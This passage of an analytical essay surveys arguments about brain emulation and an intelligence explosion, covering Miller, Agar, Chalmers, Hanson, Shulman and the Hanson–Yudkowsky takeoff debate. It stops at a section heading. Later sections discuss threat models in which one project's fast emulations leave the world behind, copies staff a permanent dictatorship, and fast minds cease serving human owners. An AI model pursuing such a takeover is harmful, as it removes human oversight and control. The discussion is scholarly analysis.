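Kenneth Miller, a theoretical neuroscientist at Columbia University, made a more specific objection in a 2015 New York Times essay, *Will You Ever Be Able to Upload Your Brain?* The best map of mammalian brain tissue at the time covered about 1,700 synapses, and a human brain has a hundred billion times as many. Miller's "wild guess" was that mapping whole brains would take centuries, though he did not think uploading was impossible in principle.

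Miller argued that even a complete wiring map would fall far short of a mind. It might give the average strength of each connection, but real strengths change within thousandths of a second as signals pass, and over minutes to years as the brain learns. These changes differ from synapse to synapse, and each synapse contains more than a thousand kinds of protein. He compared a wiring map to a description of air traffic that gives only the average number of flights between each pair of airports.

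The guess of centuries already looks too long. The fruit fly map published in 2024 has about 50 million synapses, roughly 30,000 times as many as the tissue Miller mentioned. If maps kept growing at that pace, they would reach the scale of the human brain in about 13 years. Two points are too few to establish a trend, and Miller distrusted this kind of extrapolation, but it shows that a pessimistic guess can quickly become outdated.

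His point about what a map leaves out has held up much better. The fly model that came from that map cannot learn either. Kurzweil did allow for complicated synapses, with 1,000 calculations per signal and 10,000 bits per connection. His estimates include computing power and memory for the missing detail, but somebody still has to measure that detail and find the rules.

### Agar's wager

In *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading* (2011), Nicholas Agar, a philosopher at Victoria University of Wellington, argued that people should refuse uploading even if engineers solve all these problems and it becomes available. He starts from John Searle's Chinese Room thought experiment. Searle imagines sitting in a room with a huge rule book in English that tells him which Chinese characters to pass out in reply to those that people pass in. He answers perfectly without understanding any Chinese. Searle concludes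 that computers, which also follow rules for handling symbols, never understand anything either.

Uploading gives a person a far more powerful mind if Kurzweil is right, but if Searle is right it kills them and leaves a machine with no conscious thoughts in their place. Someone who refuses to upload stays alive either way, and still gets whatever enhancements a biological brain can take. Agar thinks most philosophers of mind reject Searle's argument, but that intelligent people disagree about it and nobody should put the chance that Searle is right at zero. He thinks a chance of 20 per cent, or even less, is enough to make uploading irrational.

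Whether it is enough depends on how good the uploaded life would be. If death has a value of 0, life with the safer enhancements a value of 1, and a successful upload a value of *k*, then uploading is the better bet when (1 − *p*) × *k* is greater than 1, where *p* is the chance that Searle is right. If *p* is 20 per cent, *k* has to be more than 1.25. At that probability, the wager works only for people who think a successful upload would be less than 25 per cent better than life with the safer enhancements.

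Agar argues for this by comparison with money. The first million dollars buys most of what people want, so a hundred million is not a hundred times as good. He expects medicine to give people very long and healthy lives before uploading arrives, which would satisfy most of their desires. A vastly greater intelligence might even take away things they value now, such as caring about their children. This argument is plausible for many people. But someone who wants above all to understand the universe could reasonably put *k* much higher, and so could someone with a terminal illness, as Agar concedes.

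Kurzweil admits that science cannot settle who is conscious. He replies that uploads will be clever and emotionally convincing enough for people to accept them as conscious, and that they will "get mad" at anyone who doesn't. Agar answers that Searle predicts the same behaviour from uploads that are not conscious. Replacing the brain gradually would not settle the question either, and nor would the button in Moravec's imagined operation, since a patient whose conscious mind was shrinking would go on performing every task and might never notice.

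Chalmers thinks a faithful copy would probably be conscious. But the wager is about whether a person should upload, and it does little to show that emulations would not change the world. Agar expects some people to upload however irrational it is. A single volunteer with the right skills could then be copied into a workforce of millions. If Searle is right, none of those workers would be conscious, but they would do the same work.

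## Chalmers: from an emulated brain to superintelligence

Kurzweil's case depends on his growth curves, but the philosopher David Chalmers, now at New York University, wanted an argument for an intelligence explosion that would hold even if all of Kurzweil's dates were wrong. His 2010 paper breaks I. J. Good's reasoning into numbered premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise fails. Brain emulation is his main reason for expecting machines as intelligent as people, but he is much more doubtful that it leads to machines more intelligent than people.

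### The argument in premises

Chalmers distinguishes three levels of machine intelligence. Human-level AI is at least as intelligent as an average person. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far above the most intelligent person as that person is above a mouse. The argument runs:

1. Absent defeaters, human-level AI will exist before long.
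2. Once human-level AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, again absent defeaters.
4. Therefore, absent defeaters, AI++ will arrive before too long.

Here "before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so a singularity could come two hundred years after Kurzweil's date and still be consistent with Chalmers's claim.

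A defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using an ability they have to create intelligent systems. Nuclear war, a ban on the research, or a general loss of interest could each be one. The term doesn't cover everything that might prevent a singularity, because that would make the argument's conclusion almost empty. If better minds turn out to be too hard to design, one of the premises is false, because the ability never existed.

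Chalmers thought the most likely defeater was a lack of will. The consensus among cadets and staff he spoke with at the West Point military academy was that the US government would not block the research, since a foreign power might then get there first. According to FQxI's *Could AI Become Conscious?*, Dario Amodei of the AI company Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that developers must improve their models more slowly, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said much the same later that day. But a premise that allows decades can still hold if development is delayed considerably rather than stopped.

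### The emulation argument

Chalmers supports the first premise with a smaller argument in three steps, and critics have attacked each of them.

| Step | What a critic must deny | Critics |
|---|---|---|
| The human brain is a machine | That the brain consists of parts interacting according to laws, or that people are no more than machines | Lucas; some dualists |
| People will be able to emulate it before long | That a computer can reproduce what the brain does, or that anyone will manage it within centuries | Penrose, Dreyfus |
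| An emulation would be human-level AI | That something which behaves like a person is intelligent | Searle, Block |

Gödel's theorem shows that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued from this that people can see the truth of statements a given machine cannot prove, so people must be more than machines. The physicist Roger Penrose holds that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus denied that people think by applying rules to symbols.

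Chalmers thinks these objections fail, but he also argues that they would not matter even if they succeeded. His premises don't require AI to be an ordinary computer program. If Penrose is right, engineers could build a device that uses the same quantum processes as the brain. Dreyfus's view allows for networks of simple units that work somewhat like neurons.

With this reply to Penrose, Chalmers can still defend human-level AI, but not whole-brain emulation. Later in the paper, he accepts that if neurons do something no computer can calculate, no program can duplicate a brain. A brain built from special quantum hardware might still think, but nobody could count on loading it onto a faster computer or starting a thousand copies, which were the main attractions of emulation.

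Searle's Chinese Room and a thought experiment by the philosopher Ned Block raise a different problem, that a machine could seem intelligent without understanding or thinking. Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in a huge table. Chalmers avoids both objections by measuring intelligence, for this argument, purely by behaviour. A machine that produced superintelligent work would transform the world whether or not it understood anything. Block's example also doesn't count against emulation in particular, because an emulation has to reproduce the brain's internal workings as well as its replies.

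That leaves the view that a nonphysical mind acts on the neurons. Chalmers is a milder kind of dualist who thinks consciousness is something over and above the brain's physical processes. He sees little evidence that it interferes with them in a way nobody could emulate, though he doesn't consider the matter entirely settled.

His case is weaker on timing. He argues that computers can simulate physical processes as closely as anyone likes, and that science keeps getting better at it. This is a good reason to think emulation is possible, but not a basis for predicting when it will arrive. Chalmers offered a rough timetable in 2012, when he replied to 26 commentaries on the paper. He expected good simulations of individual cells, their connections and their plasticity by the end of this century. He allowed another century for whatever else matters inside neurons and in the brain's overall layout,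 and a third, ending around 2300, for the body and its surroundings. He meant these dates as conservative guesses rather than scientific predictions.

The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield objected that neurons keep adapting to new situations, so they are not fixed components. Chalmers answered that simulating the chemistry behind this would take more detail but not a different kind of work. He is probably right in principle. But modelers have been stuck on this plasticity for decades, even in the worm *C. elegans*, so the extra detail could take much of his three centuries.

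### Why a better copy is not a cleverer one

Chalmers's step from human-level AI to AI+ depends on whether the method that produces human-level AI is what he calls extendible, meaning that people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. If it is, AI+ follows almost by definition.

Some methods of creating intelligence are not extendible. People already produce human-level intelligence by having children, but Chalmers points out that better sex does not produce genius babies. He also calls brain emulation "not obviously extendible", because beyond a certain point, emulating brains better does not produce more intelligent systems. He says that "brain emulation will not on its own suffice for AI+", and that if it plays a role, some other path will have to supplement it. The New Atlantis reported that he had earlier told the 2009 Singularity Summit that neither biological reproduction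 nor brain emulation is an extendible method.

Making an emulation more accurate can only bring it closer to the brain it copies. Suppose the first emulation of a physicist is confused and forgetful. Better scans and better models of synapses could make it as good at physics as she was, but no better. A program that learns isn't a copy of anyone, so enlarging it or training it for longer may make it better than any person.

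If each generation of minds is δ times as capable as the last, *n* generations multiply capability by δ^*n*. A hundredfold increase takes 49 generations if δ is 1.1, and 12 if it is 1.5. If each generation only copies the last perfectly, δ is exactly 1 and capability never increases.

Running the emulation faster doesn't help either, because Chalmers treats speed and intelligence as independent. The physicist would have the same ideas sooner, which doesn't count as an increase in intelligence.

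Two years later, Chalmers was less strict about this. Replying to Drew McDermott, an AI researcher who had doubted that AI++ was possible, he imagined a being that does in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years. He thought such a being would be at least as far above people as people are above dogs. He also agreed with Marcus Hutter, another commentator, that the line between speed and intelligence is hard to draw.

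A few hundred emulated physicists would need a speed-up of about 158 million to fit five years of work into a second. At Minsky's speed-up of a million, they would take a little over two and a half minutes. But much of the Manhattan Project consisted of building huge plants to produce uranium and plutonium, and faster physicists could not have sped up the construction. The example also changes what Chalmers is arguing for. The emulated physicists might transform the world, but none of them would be more intelligent than the most intelligent human. Chalmers calls the result "quite close to a singularity", which is fair if that means it falls short of one.

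### What would have to be added

Chalmers suggests three ways in which emulation could still lead to AI+. Fast or numerous emulations might invent it sooner than people would. Researchers might modify emulated brains to make them more intelligent. Or they might learn enough from brain simulations to build something better.

Scanning the most brilliant person alive would help a little by bringing emulations to the top of the human range, but AI+ must exceed that range.

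An obvious modification is to add neurons, but a scan records connections only for the neurons the person had. Somebody would have to design the wiring for the new ones, which requires a theory of how the brain works, or let it develop through growth and learning, as it does in a child. Letting it develop would depend on the slow changes in synapses that neuroscientists understand least.

Trial and error looks more promising because it needs no theory. Researchers could back up the emulation, change one setting, such as how readily synapses strengthen, and give it a month to learn something difficult. If it did better than the original, they would keep the change and try another. At a speed-up of 1,000, each trial would take about 44 minutes, so a laboratory running a thousand copies could test more than 30,000 changes a day. This would be artificial evolution starting from a human brain,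 and Chalmers counts artificial evolution among the methods likely to be extendible.

It would also need about a million times as much computing as one emulation running in real time. The researchers would need a test that measured general ability and not just skill at the test. Evolution may also have tuned the brain so well that every small change makes it worse. Chalmers doubts this because there are so many ways to alter a mind, and designers can also jump to a quite different design. But they would need to know something about which designs are likely to be good.

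Most of the trials would probably fail, and if emulations are conscious, each failure would leave a damaged person in the computer. Deleting them would hardly solve the problem. Chalmers says that switching off a simulated world with conscious inhabitants would be a form of genocide.

If researchers understood the brain well enough to redesign it, they could probably use that knowledge to write a learning program from scratch, which wouldn't need any particular person's memories. Emulation would then have served as a research tool, and the AI+ would come from that program.

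Chalmers can accept all this. His argument requires only that a non-extendible method would soon lead people to an extendible one, and he thinks emulation would greatly help the search. That is plausible given decades and a large staff of fast, tireless scientists. But this is an argument that enough good research eventually succeeds, and it gives no particular reason to think that copying brains leads to superintelligence.

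### From AI+ to AI++

The last step depends on Chalmers's proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the thesis is false, the explosion may level off. Suppose one generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, the next gains only 5 per cent, the one after that 2.5 per cent, and so on. However long this continues, the total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent.

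Chalmers thinks the returns are more likely to grow. He compares Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer, with an average person, who would have designed nothing of importance. A modest difference in ability seems to have produced an enormous difference in results. But Turing also had decades of mathematical logic to build on, so his ability doesn't account for the whole difference.

Chalmers restates the argument so that it doesn't depend on intelligence being a single quantity. It can use any ability, such as programming, that helps its possessor create systems with more of it. A program that is better at programming than its makers might write a still better one. The increase would matter to everyone else if other abilities, such as scientific reasoning, rose with it. Chalmers considers it an open question how far they would.

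A teacher at one of Chalmers's talks in Berkeley applied Good's argument to schools, and Chalmers retells this version in his reply. A superteacher, better than any existing teacher, could train even better teachers, who could train better ones still, leading to a "teaching explosion". Nobody expects this to happen. Chalmers suggests that being 10 per cent better at teaching may not produce pupils who are 10 per cent better at it, and that the brain's limited capacity may eventually stop the process. He thinks the design of AI may escape both problems. An unmodified emulation would still have the second one, because it would have the same limits as a human brain.

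Chalmers was a little disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries focused on the proportionality thesis, which he thought might decide the whole question. The philosopher David Thorstad has since criticised the thesis at length.

### Would the person survive?

Agar's wager about uploading depended on the chance that an upload would not be conscious, and Chalmers argues that this chance is small. Suppose an operation like Moravec's replaces a patient's neurons one at a time with perfect substitutes, so that the patient's behaviour never changes. Consciousness must then vanish suddenly, fade away or remain.

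If consciousness vanished suddenly as a patient's neurons were gradually replaced, replacing a single neuron, or even part of one, would make the difference between a full inner life and none. If it faded, the patient would at some stage see the world in black and white while sincerely believing that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds both hard to believe and concludes that consciousness would remain. If so, consciousness depends on how the parts are organised, not on what they are made of, and a complete emulation would be conscious too. This is a good argument against Agar, who thought a patient's mind might shrink unnoticed, but it isn't a proof, because Chalmers concedes in his reply that fading, though strange, is logically possible.

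Even if an upload is conscious, it might not be the same person as the original. Suppose a scanner uploads Dave without harming him. The biological Dave carries on with his life, and most people would regard the digital one as a copy. Killing the biological Dave would not seem to turn the copy into Dave. On the other hand, suppose a surgeon replaces 1 per cent of Dave's brain each month for 100 months. No single replacement seems to kill him, so he should still be there at the end. If he survives that, he should also survive the same operation done in hours, in minutes or even all at once.

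The two arguments lead to opposite conclusions about destructive uploading. Chalmers leans towards thinking that a person would survive it, but says he would hesitate before trying it. In *Mind Uploading*, a book chapter drawn from the paper, Chalmers (2014) calls gradual uploading "certainly the safest method". Other philosophers are also divided. In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, 38 per cent thought a person would survive a teleporter that destroys the body and rebuilds it from new matter, and 31 per cent thought the person would die.

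Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider objected that a destructive upload would make a person jump from one place to another without crossing the space between, which objects do not do. Chalmers answered that a university can move this way by decree. The reply works if people are like universities in this respect, but many would want a reason to think they are. Chalmers also takes seriously the possibility that there is no deep fact about survival. In that case, uploading would be nearly as good as waking up after a night's sleep, because people do not survive sleep in the deep sense either.

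This affects whether uploading is worth having. Scanning still destroys the brain, so early volunteers would get the kind of uploading that makes Chalmers hesitate. He would gladly accept gradual uploading, but that needs tiny devices that nobody knows how to build.

Making an upload more intelligent than any human adds the risk that the original person won't survive the changes. In a passage that Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) reprints, Schneider warns that after too many enhancements "the person who remains may not even be you". Chalmers thinks a person could survive even a complete redesign if it was gradual and each stage was psychologically continuous with the one before. Trial and error on thousands of copies would not fit those conditions well. People who want to be uploaded so that they can live longer might therefore have good reason to refuse the changes that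 a singularity requires.

### His forecasts, and whether the argument still needs emulation

In 2010, Chalmers wrote that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but he put the chance that it would arrive before 2100 at over one half. He thought the main obstacle was software, since nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms, so he considered hardware trends a poor guide to when it would arrive.

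Within ten years, Chalmers began to see another route. He wrote in *Philosophers On GPT-3 (updated with replies by GPT-3)* that GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, suggested "a potential mindless path" to AGI. Later, in WashU's *Q&A*, he said language models were the first systems that anyone could seriously compare with human-level intelligence, although they still fell short in many ways.

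*Are you a ‘PHILOSOPHICAL ZOMBIE’?* (ry, 2026), a transcript of Chalmers's conversation with the broadcaster Chris Hayes, gives his view as of June 2026. He mentioned a model that people took for the human 74 per cent of the time in five-minute Turing tests, but he thought an expert with two hours could still tell the difference. Doing a job is harder to fake than conversation. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* reports that models still struggle with complex real-world tasks, and describes experiments in which AI managers run a real café and a shop, dealing with staff, suppliers and government paperwork.

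The best systems in late 2026 are therefore far above the average person at some kinds of mental work and below at others. Chalmers's definition of human-level AI uses a single scale, so it provides no way to score them. His forecast has more than thirteen years left to run, but he looks likely to be surprised before then. He also seems to have underrated hardware. He told Hayes that the neural network that set off the current boom in 2012 was built much like earlier ones, and that the big difference was computing power. Kurzweil was closer to the truth about hardware, although he expected the designs to come from studying the brain.

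When Chalmers wrote the paper, every approach to AI had proved disappointing, but emulation gave him a reason to believe in human-level machines. His other main reason was that evolution had produced intelligence without foresight, so engineers ought to be able to do it faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom objected that evolution may produce intelligence only by extraordinary luck, and that people would still find themselves on one of the rare planets where it happened. Chalmers accepted the objection and gave emulation "the primary role".

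Chalmers's conservative timetable allowed three centuries for emulation, yet he thought human-level AI more likely than not by 2100. Unless he expected emulation much sooner than that timetable allowed, his forecast must have rested mainly on other routes.

Machine learning is now by far the most likely route to human-level AI. Unlike emulation, it is also probably extendible, according to Chalmers, because people can improve the learning algorithm and train the system for longer. The same method could therefore produce both human-level AI and AI+. In 2020 he noted that GPT-3 could even design machine-learning models, though none as powerful as itself. By his reasoning, an explosion starts when systems can reliably design better ones, which does not require scanning a brain.

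Emulation is still a fallback in the argument. If machine learning stalled below the human level, the brain would still be evidence that the level is reachable, and copying one would still be a possible way to reach it. Chalmers also preferred emulation because emulated people would start with human values, whose faults are at least familiar. He wanted human-based AI to come first if possible, but thought it was probably unrealistic to hold back all other AI research until it did.

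## Hanson: an economy of copied workers

Chalmers doubted that copying brains would by itself produce minds better than human ones. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who had spent nine years in AI research, thinks copying would transform the world even if nobody became more intelligent. Once a company can copy a skilled worker for the price of a computer, the supply of labour can grow as fast as factories build computers, and the economy grows with it. Hanson uses "singularity" to mean a sudden and lasting jump in economic growth.

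### One lawyer, many copies

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) started from the guess that designing AI from scratch might be one of the hardest tasks people ever take on. If so, people might learn to model synapses and brain cells, and so copy whole brains, well before they could program intelligence.

Hanson's example is an uploaded contract lawyer who doesn't care whether there are more people like her. She agrees to a copy if the copy could earn enough for a life worth living. A lender can pay for the computer and body the copy needs, then recover the money from the copy's wages. She keeps making copies as long as the pay is above the lowest income she would accept, so contract lawyers' wages soon fall to about that level. Many existing contract lawyers lose their jobs, although there are now more contract lawyers than ever and a large fraction of them are copies of her.

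Even if most uploads refused to copy themselves like this, the few who agreed would soon outnumber the rest. Hanson expected the same selection to change what uploads value, until most of them were content to work hard for very little pay. Total wealth would meanwhile rise, so he advised readers to own shares and property instead of relying on wages. If politicians felt they had to act, he wanted them to tax copying instead of banning it, and to give the money to the people who lost out.

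### The growth model

Hanson later put the argument into a standard model of economic growth, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*. It covers any machine that can replace a human worker, and he names uploads as one way to get such machines. Output depends on four things:

*Y* = *A* × *L*^0.25 × *K*^0.5 × *M*^0.02

*Y* is output, *A* is the general level of technology, *L* is labour, *M* is ordinary computers, and *K* is all other capital, such as factories and roads. The exponents show how much each input matters. One per cent more labour, for example, raises output by about 0.25 per cent. If *g* is the yearly growth of output in per cent, and technology improves by 1 per cent a year, then

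*g* = 1 + 0.25 × (growth of labour) + 0.5 × (growth of other capital) + 0.02 × (growth of computers)

Investors add capital until another dollar of it earns only the going rate of return. When growth is steady, capital other than computers therefore grows as fast as output, at *g*. Hanson assumes that the price of computers halves every two years, a fall of about 34.7 per cent a year with continuous compounding, so the stock of computers grows at *g* + 34.7 per cent a year.

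Suppose first that nobody can buy more labour, which grows only with the human population, at 1.5 per cent a year:

*g* = 1 + 0.25 × 1.5 + 0.5*g* + 0.02 × (*g* + 34.7)

Collecting the terms in *g* gives 0.48*g* = 2.07, so the economy grows by 4.3 per cent a year and doubles every 16 years. This is roughly how fast the world economy has been growing.

Now suppose companies can buy workers in the form of computers. They do so whenever the wage more than repays the cost, and human workers soon become a tiny part of the total. Labour then grows as fast as computers do:

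*g* = 1 + 0.25 × (*g* + 34.7) + 0.5*g* + 0.02 × (*g* + 34.7)

This gives 0.23*g* = 10.4, so the economy grows by 45 per cent a year and doubles every 18 months. The number of artificial workers doubles about every ten months. Wages fall along with the price of computers, halving every two years. People who own a constant share of the capital still get richer quickly, but people who own nothing do not.

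Nearly all of this acceleration depends on computers continuing to get cheaper, as the same equations show with slower price falls:

| Time for computer prices to halve | Growth with human labour only | Growth with copied labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 4.3% a year | 45% a year |
| 10 years | 3.2% a year | 12.5% a year |
| Never | 2.9% a year | 4.3% a year |

With constant computer prices, an economy of copied workers would grow only as fast as Hanson's ordinary economy. Growth also depends on the exponents, which add up to 0.77, so doubling every input raises output by only about 70 per cent. Hanson chose these numbers to be cautious. Raising the exponents by a fifth cuts the doubling time to less than six months.

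In another version, technology improves as companies gain experience of production. Growth then becomes extremely sensitive to how much work machines do. If machines take over just one twenty-fifth of labour's role, steady growth is no longer possible and the growth rate rises without limit. Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* objects that models of this kind are too sensitive to returns to investment. If those returns diminish even slightly, growth eventually settles down, and if they increase even slightly, output goes to infinity. This is a good reason to distrust the infinite versions. The objection is weaker against the 45 per cent version, which already has diminishing returns, but that figure should not be treated as a forecast.

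### Three eras of growth

Hanson also argued from history in a 2008 IEEE Spectrum essay, *Economics Of The Singularity*, which divides the human past into three eras of fairly steady growth. The hunting economy doubled about every 250,000 years, the farming economy every 900 years, and the industrial economy every 15 years. Farming sped up growth about 250-fold, and industry about 60-fold. If another transition followed the same pattern, Hanson wrote, the world economy would soon double in "somewhere from a week to a month".

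His own figures give a slower result. Fifteen years divided by 60 is three months, and divided by 250 is about three weeks. Doubling in a month would require a 180-fold speed-up, and doubling in a week about 780-fold. The essay adds that the economy might grow a millionfold within two years of starting to double annually. A millionfold increase is 20 doublings, which would take about 14 months at three weeks per doubling but five years at three months per doubling.

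The slip is small compared with the uncertainty in the method. In June 1998, Hanson's *Long-Run Growth Trends* put the next era's doubling time between one month and four years. The 2000 version of Hanson's *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes* has each era growing about a hundred times faster than the one before, which would make the next doubling time 55 days. These estimates come from only two transitions. The figure for hunters rests on population estimates going back two million years, and Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the human trajectory* notes that Hanson took most of his output figures from one economist, Brad De Long.

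According to Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, the modern speed-up could come from growth that accelerated continuously, in which case there were no separate eras and there is no typical jump to project into the future. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson complained that his published essay opened too boldly. It said he expected a transition, while his last draft had said only that one may happen.

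The past can't show what would cause the next jump, so Hanson used a separate argument to identify the cause. Improving one small sector cannot speed up the whole economy much. Even advanced nanotechnology would mainly make manufacturing equipment cheaper, and manufacturing was less than a tenth of the American economy. But wages made up about two-thirds of income in rich countries, so a cheap replacement for human labour would affect nearly everything. This argument is more convincing than the extrapolation, and it doesn't depend on the three eras.

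### The Age of Em

Hanson developed the scenario at book length in *The Age of Em* (2016), where "em" is short for emulation. The book assumes that ems become cheap before any other kind of human-level AI exists, and uses ordinary social science to work out how they would live. In this scenario, most ems are copies of a few hundred unusually productive people. A typical em runs about a thousand times faster than a human brain, and the economy doubles every month or so. The era might last only a year or two, which a typical em would experience as one or two thousand years.

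The economist Bryan Caplan usually admires Hanson's work. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) quotes his remark that Hanson's research first strikes him as impossible and then keeps him thinking for years. But in his own review for Econlib (2016), Caplan said that even granting the technology, the book's reasoning "simply isn't very rigorous". The book describes a future society in detail, which gives critics a lot to attack. Its growth argument is easier to defend, because Hanson could be wrong about how ems organise their cities and still be right that copying makes labour abundant.

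### Copies that act as one organisation

Hanson's lawyer and her copies each bargain for themselves. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Carl Shulman, then at the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with advanced AI, argued that copies who cared more about a shared goal than about their own survival would outcompete them in the market. He called a group of such copies a superorganism.

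An organisation could save an emulated programmer when she is at her most productive, rested and undistracted, then start a fresh copy for each short job and delete it when the job is done. Shulman thought this could multiply output several times over for tasks that take less than an hour. For longer work, a copy could first study the problem, and the organisation could save her again once she knew it well. The organisation could also test teaching methods on thousands of copies and keep only the best pupil. Emulations who wanted to go on living would refuse to work this way. But if competition had already pushed wages down to the cost of running an emulation, even a modest advantage would let the superorganism outbid them for computers.

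The same method could produce loyalty. An organisation could test a saved copy exhaustively, then replace each working copy before experience changed her views. Shulman thought a government could staff its whole army and police this way, whether to protect a liberal constitution or to run a permanent dictatorship. He also thought rival states could use joint teams of trusted copies to enforce treaties. However, war might become more tempting. A nation of individuals would be horrified by a surprise attack that destroyed the enemy but killed 90 per cent of its own population, whereas a superorganism could replace its losses by making more copies.

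Hanson answered in *Shulman On Superorgs*, on Overcoming Bias, that shared values are hard to maintain. A copy who spends years in a job adapts to it, and what she learns may be hard to merge with what the others have learned. Resetting everyone to the same saved state keeps them loyal but loses much of this knowledge. He thought ordinary contracts would secure most of the gains, since an em could agree before being copied that its life would end when it could no longer pay for its computer.

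Hanson's reply is strongest for research, where a good idea may come from spending a year getting used to a problem. It is weaker for police work or routine programming, where a week-old copy may do the job well. Shulman may therefore be right about armies, which would be enough for his worst case, even if he is wrong about research.

### The argument with Yudkowsky

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated whether one project could suddenly leave the rest of the world behind, first on Hanson's blog in late 2008 and again in person in June 2011. The blog dispute is known as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, after "foom", their word for such a takeoff.

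Hanson expected dozens of groups to compete once less than a billion dollars could buy a 1 per cent chance of making an emulation. The first success would attract enormous investment, and he couldn't see how the leader could stay much more than a year ahead. The leader would find ways to run its emulation hundreds or thousands of times more cheaply, but further savings would soon get hard to find. Its owners would become extremely rich but wouldn't take over the world.

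Yudkowsky thought that emulations were modified humans and that Hanson was describing ordinary history at a higher speed, but he doubted that it could stay ordinary. He argued that anyone who could make an emulation a thousand times cheaper without driving it insane would know enough to make it more intelligent. Hanson replied that the first emulation would probably include far more detail than it needed, so its builders could remove some without understanding the mind. The two tasks differ because builders can check a simplified emulation against the original but have no such standard for a mind that is supposed to be better.

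Yudkowsky also found it unbelievable that vast numbers of fast minds with human drives would keep working for slow biological owners. Hanson replied that short people could band together and kill tall people but don't, because the two groups live and trade with each other. Shulman, who joined the debate, answered that trade protects people only while their work is worth something. In Hanson's own scenario, most human labour is eventually worth less than the cost of keeping a human alive.

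Shulman gave the most precise argument for a sudden takeoff in Overcoming Bias' *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*. Let *s* be the total research done so far on making emulations better, in researcher-years, *h* the project's computers, and *e* the number of emulated researchers each computer can run. Then

d*s*/d*t* = *h* × *e*

and *e* rises as *s* rises. Suppose a project has already used 20,000 researcher-years, and *e* grows in proportion to *s*. (The numbers are invented.) With computers for 2,000 emulated researchers, the total doubles in seven years. With computers for a million, it doubles in five days. Even if *e* grows only with the square root of *s*, the larger project makes its emulations 26 times cheaper to run within a year. A government that gave the project its server farms could therefore turn slow progress into an explosion almost overnight.

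The equation assumes that a million researchers are 500 times as useful as 2,000, and that they never have to wait for a test to finish. It also assumes that emulations keep getting cheaper. If removing unnecessary detail can make an emulation at most a thousand times cheaper, the explosion stops there, leaving many workers who are no more intelligent than before.

Hanson's main objection was economic. Suppose the leader can run an emulated engineer for 1 dollar an hour and rent her out for 40. Every hour she spends on the leader's own research costs it 40 dollars in lost rent, which is what a competitor would pay to hire her. The leader makes a large profit, but its research is no cheaper than a competitor's. This objection holds if the leader rents its engineers out. Shulman thought the leader would instead keep them to itself, so competitors couldn't hire them at any price, or that a government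 would seize the project first.

They also measured the lead differently. A one-year lead is unremarkable between two companies staffed by humans, but if the leader's researchers were emulations running 1,000 times faster, they would have a thousand years to think before anyone caught up. Hanson's reassurance therefore depends on early emulations being too slow or too expensive for this to matter, which is likely for the very first ones but becomes less likely with every improvement.

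### Wages, energy and cheaper AI

Nobody will hire an emulation that costs more per hour than a person. A million-dollar computer that runs continuously for five years costs about 23 dollars an hour, before electricity. In his 2008 essay, Hanson guessed that the first emulation might cost many billions of dollars, the first copy millions, and the millionth copy a few thousand or less. If so, emulations would start in the best-paid jobs and spread to other jobs as they got cheaper. The cost per hour depends on how much detail a copy needs, but in Hanson's model a high cost only delays the transition, provided computers keep getting cheaper.

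Physical limits are a more serious problem. When a reader of Arnold Kling's Econlib post on the essay (2008) asked what it could mean for the economy to double in a month, Kling replied that it would produce twice as much real stuff every month. Hanson's growth model makes such fast growth too easy by assuming that new factories and computers are ready as soon as someone pays for them. If a chip factory takes three years to build and the number of artificial workers doubles every ten months, builders have to start enough factories today to add about eleven times the present workforce.

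Energy sets another limit. People use roughly 20 terawatts of power, and about 174,000 terawatts of sunlight reach the Earth. If energy use grows in step with output, 13 doublings would bring it to about the full amount of that sunlight. An economy that doubles every 18 months would reach that point in about 20 years, and one that doubles every month would reach it in just over a year. A commenter on Overcoming Bias argued that once energy and materials run short, an economy of digital workers can grow only as fast as its computers become more efficient, perhaps 2 per cent a year. Hanson accepts that growth would eventually reach limits. Thirteen doublings would still be more than he counts in any of the three past eras, so the limits allow a brief period of growth that brings enormous change.

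The objection that has gained the most support since 1994 is that cheaper AI will take over the work before ems can. Readers of Overcoming Bias pointed out that planes are not simulated birds, and one offered to bet that ems' salaries would never reach 10 per cent of GDP. Another replied that people used carrier pigeons thousands of years before planes, so copying nature's design can sometimes work better for a while. Hanson's scenario depended on AI being very hard to build, and machine learning has since become a more likely route than emulation.

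His growth model survives this because its equations are the same whether an artificial worker is a copied lawyer or a program that learned law from books. Economists now apply the same reasoning to AI. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*, for instance, describes a loop in which machines replace workers and capital produces output that pays for more capital. Hanson applied for a grant from Open Philanthropy to study a transition to a world dominated by AI. In June 2023, he was still sceptical of a sudden takeoff. George Mason University's *Can we stop runaway AI* (2023) reports his view that people worry too much about the singularity, and that an AI couldn't "push a button and destroy the universe". That remark doesn't show whether he still expected emulations to come first.

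If AI comes first, an emulation will have to be cheaper than the AI, not just cheaper than a person. It could still be useful for jobs that AI does badly. Hanson calculated that if humans kept a fifth of labour's role, the economy would double every 27 months instead of 18. Emulations that took over those jobs could close the gap, except where customers insist on a living human. In his model, that would be a worthwhile gain for an economy already growing at about 31 per cent a year without them.

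## The objection that faster thinking does not give correct answers

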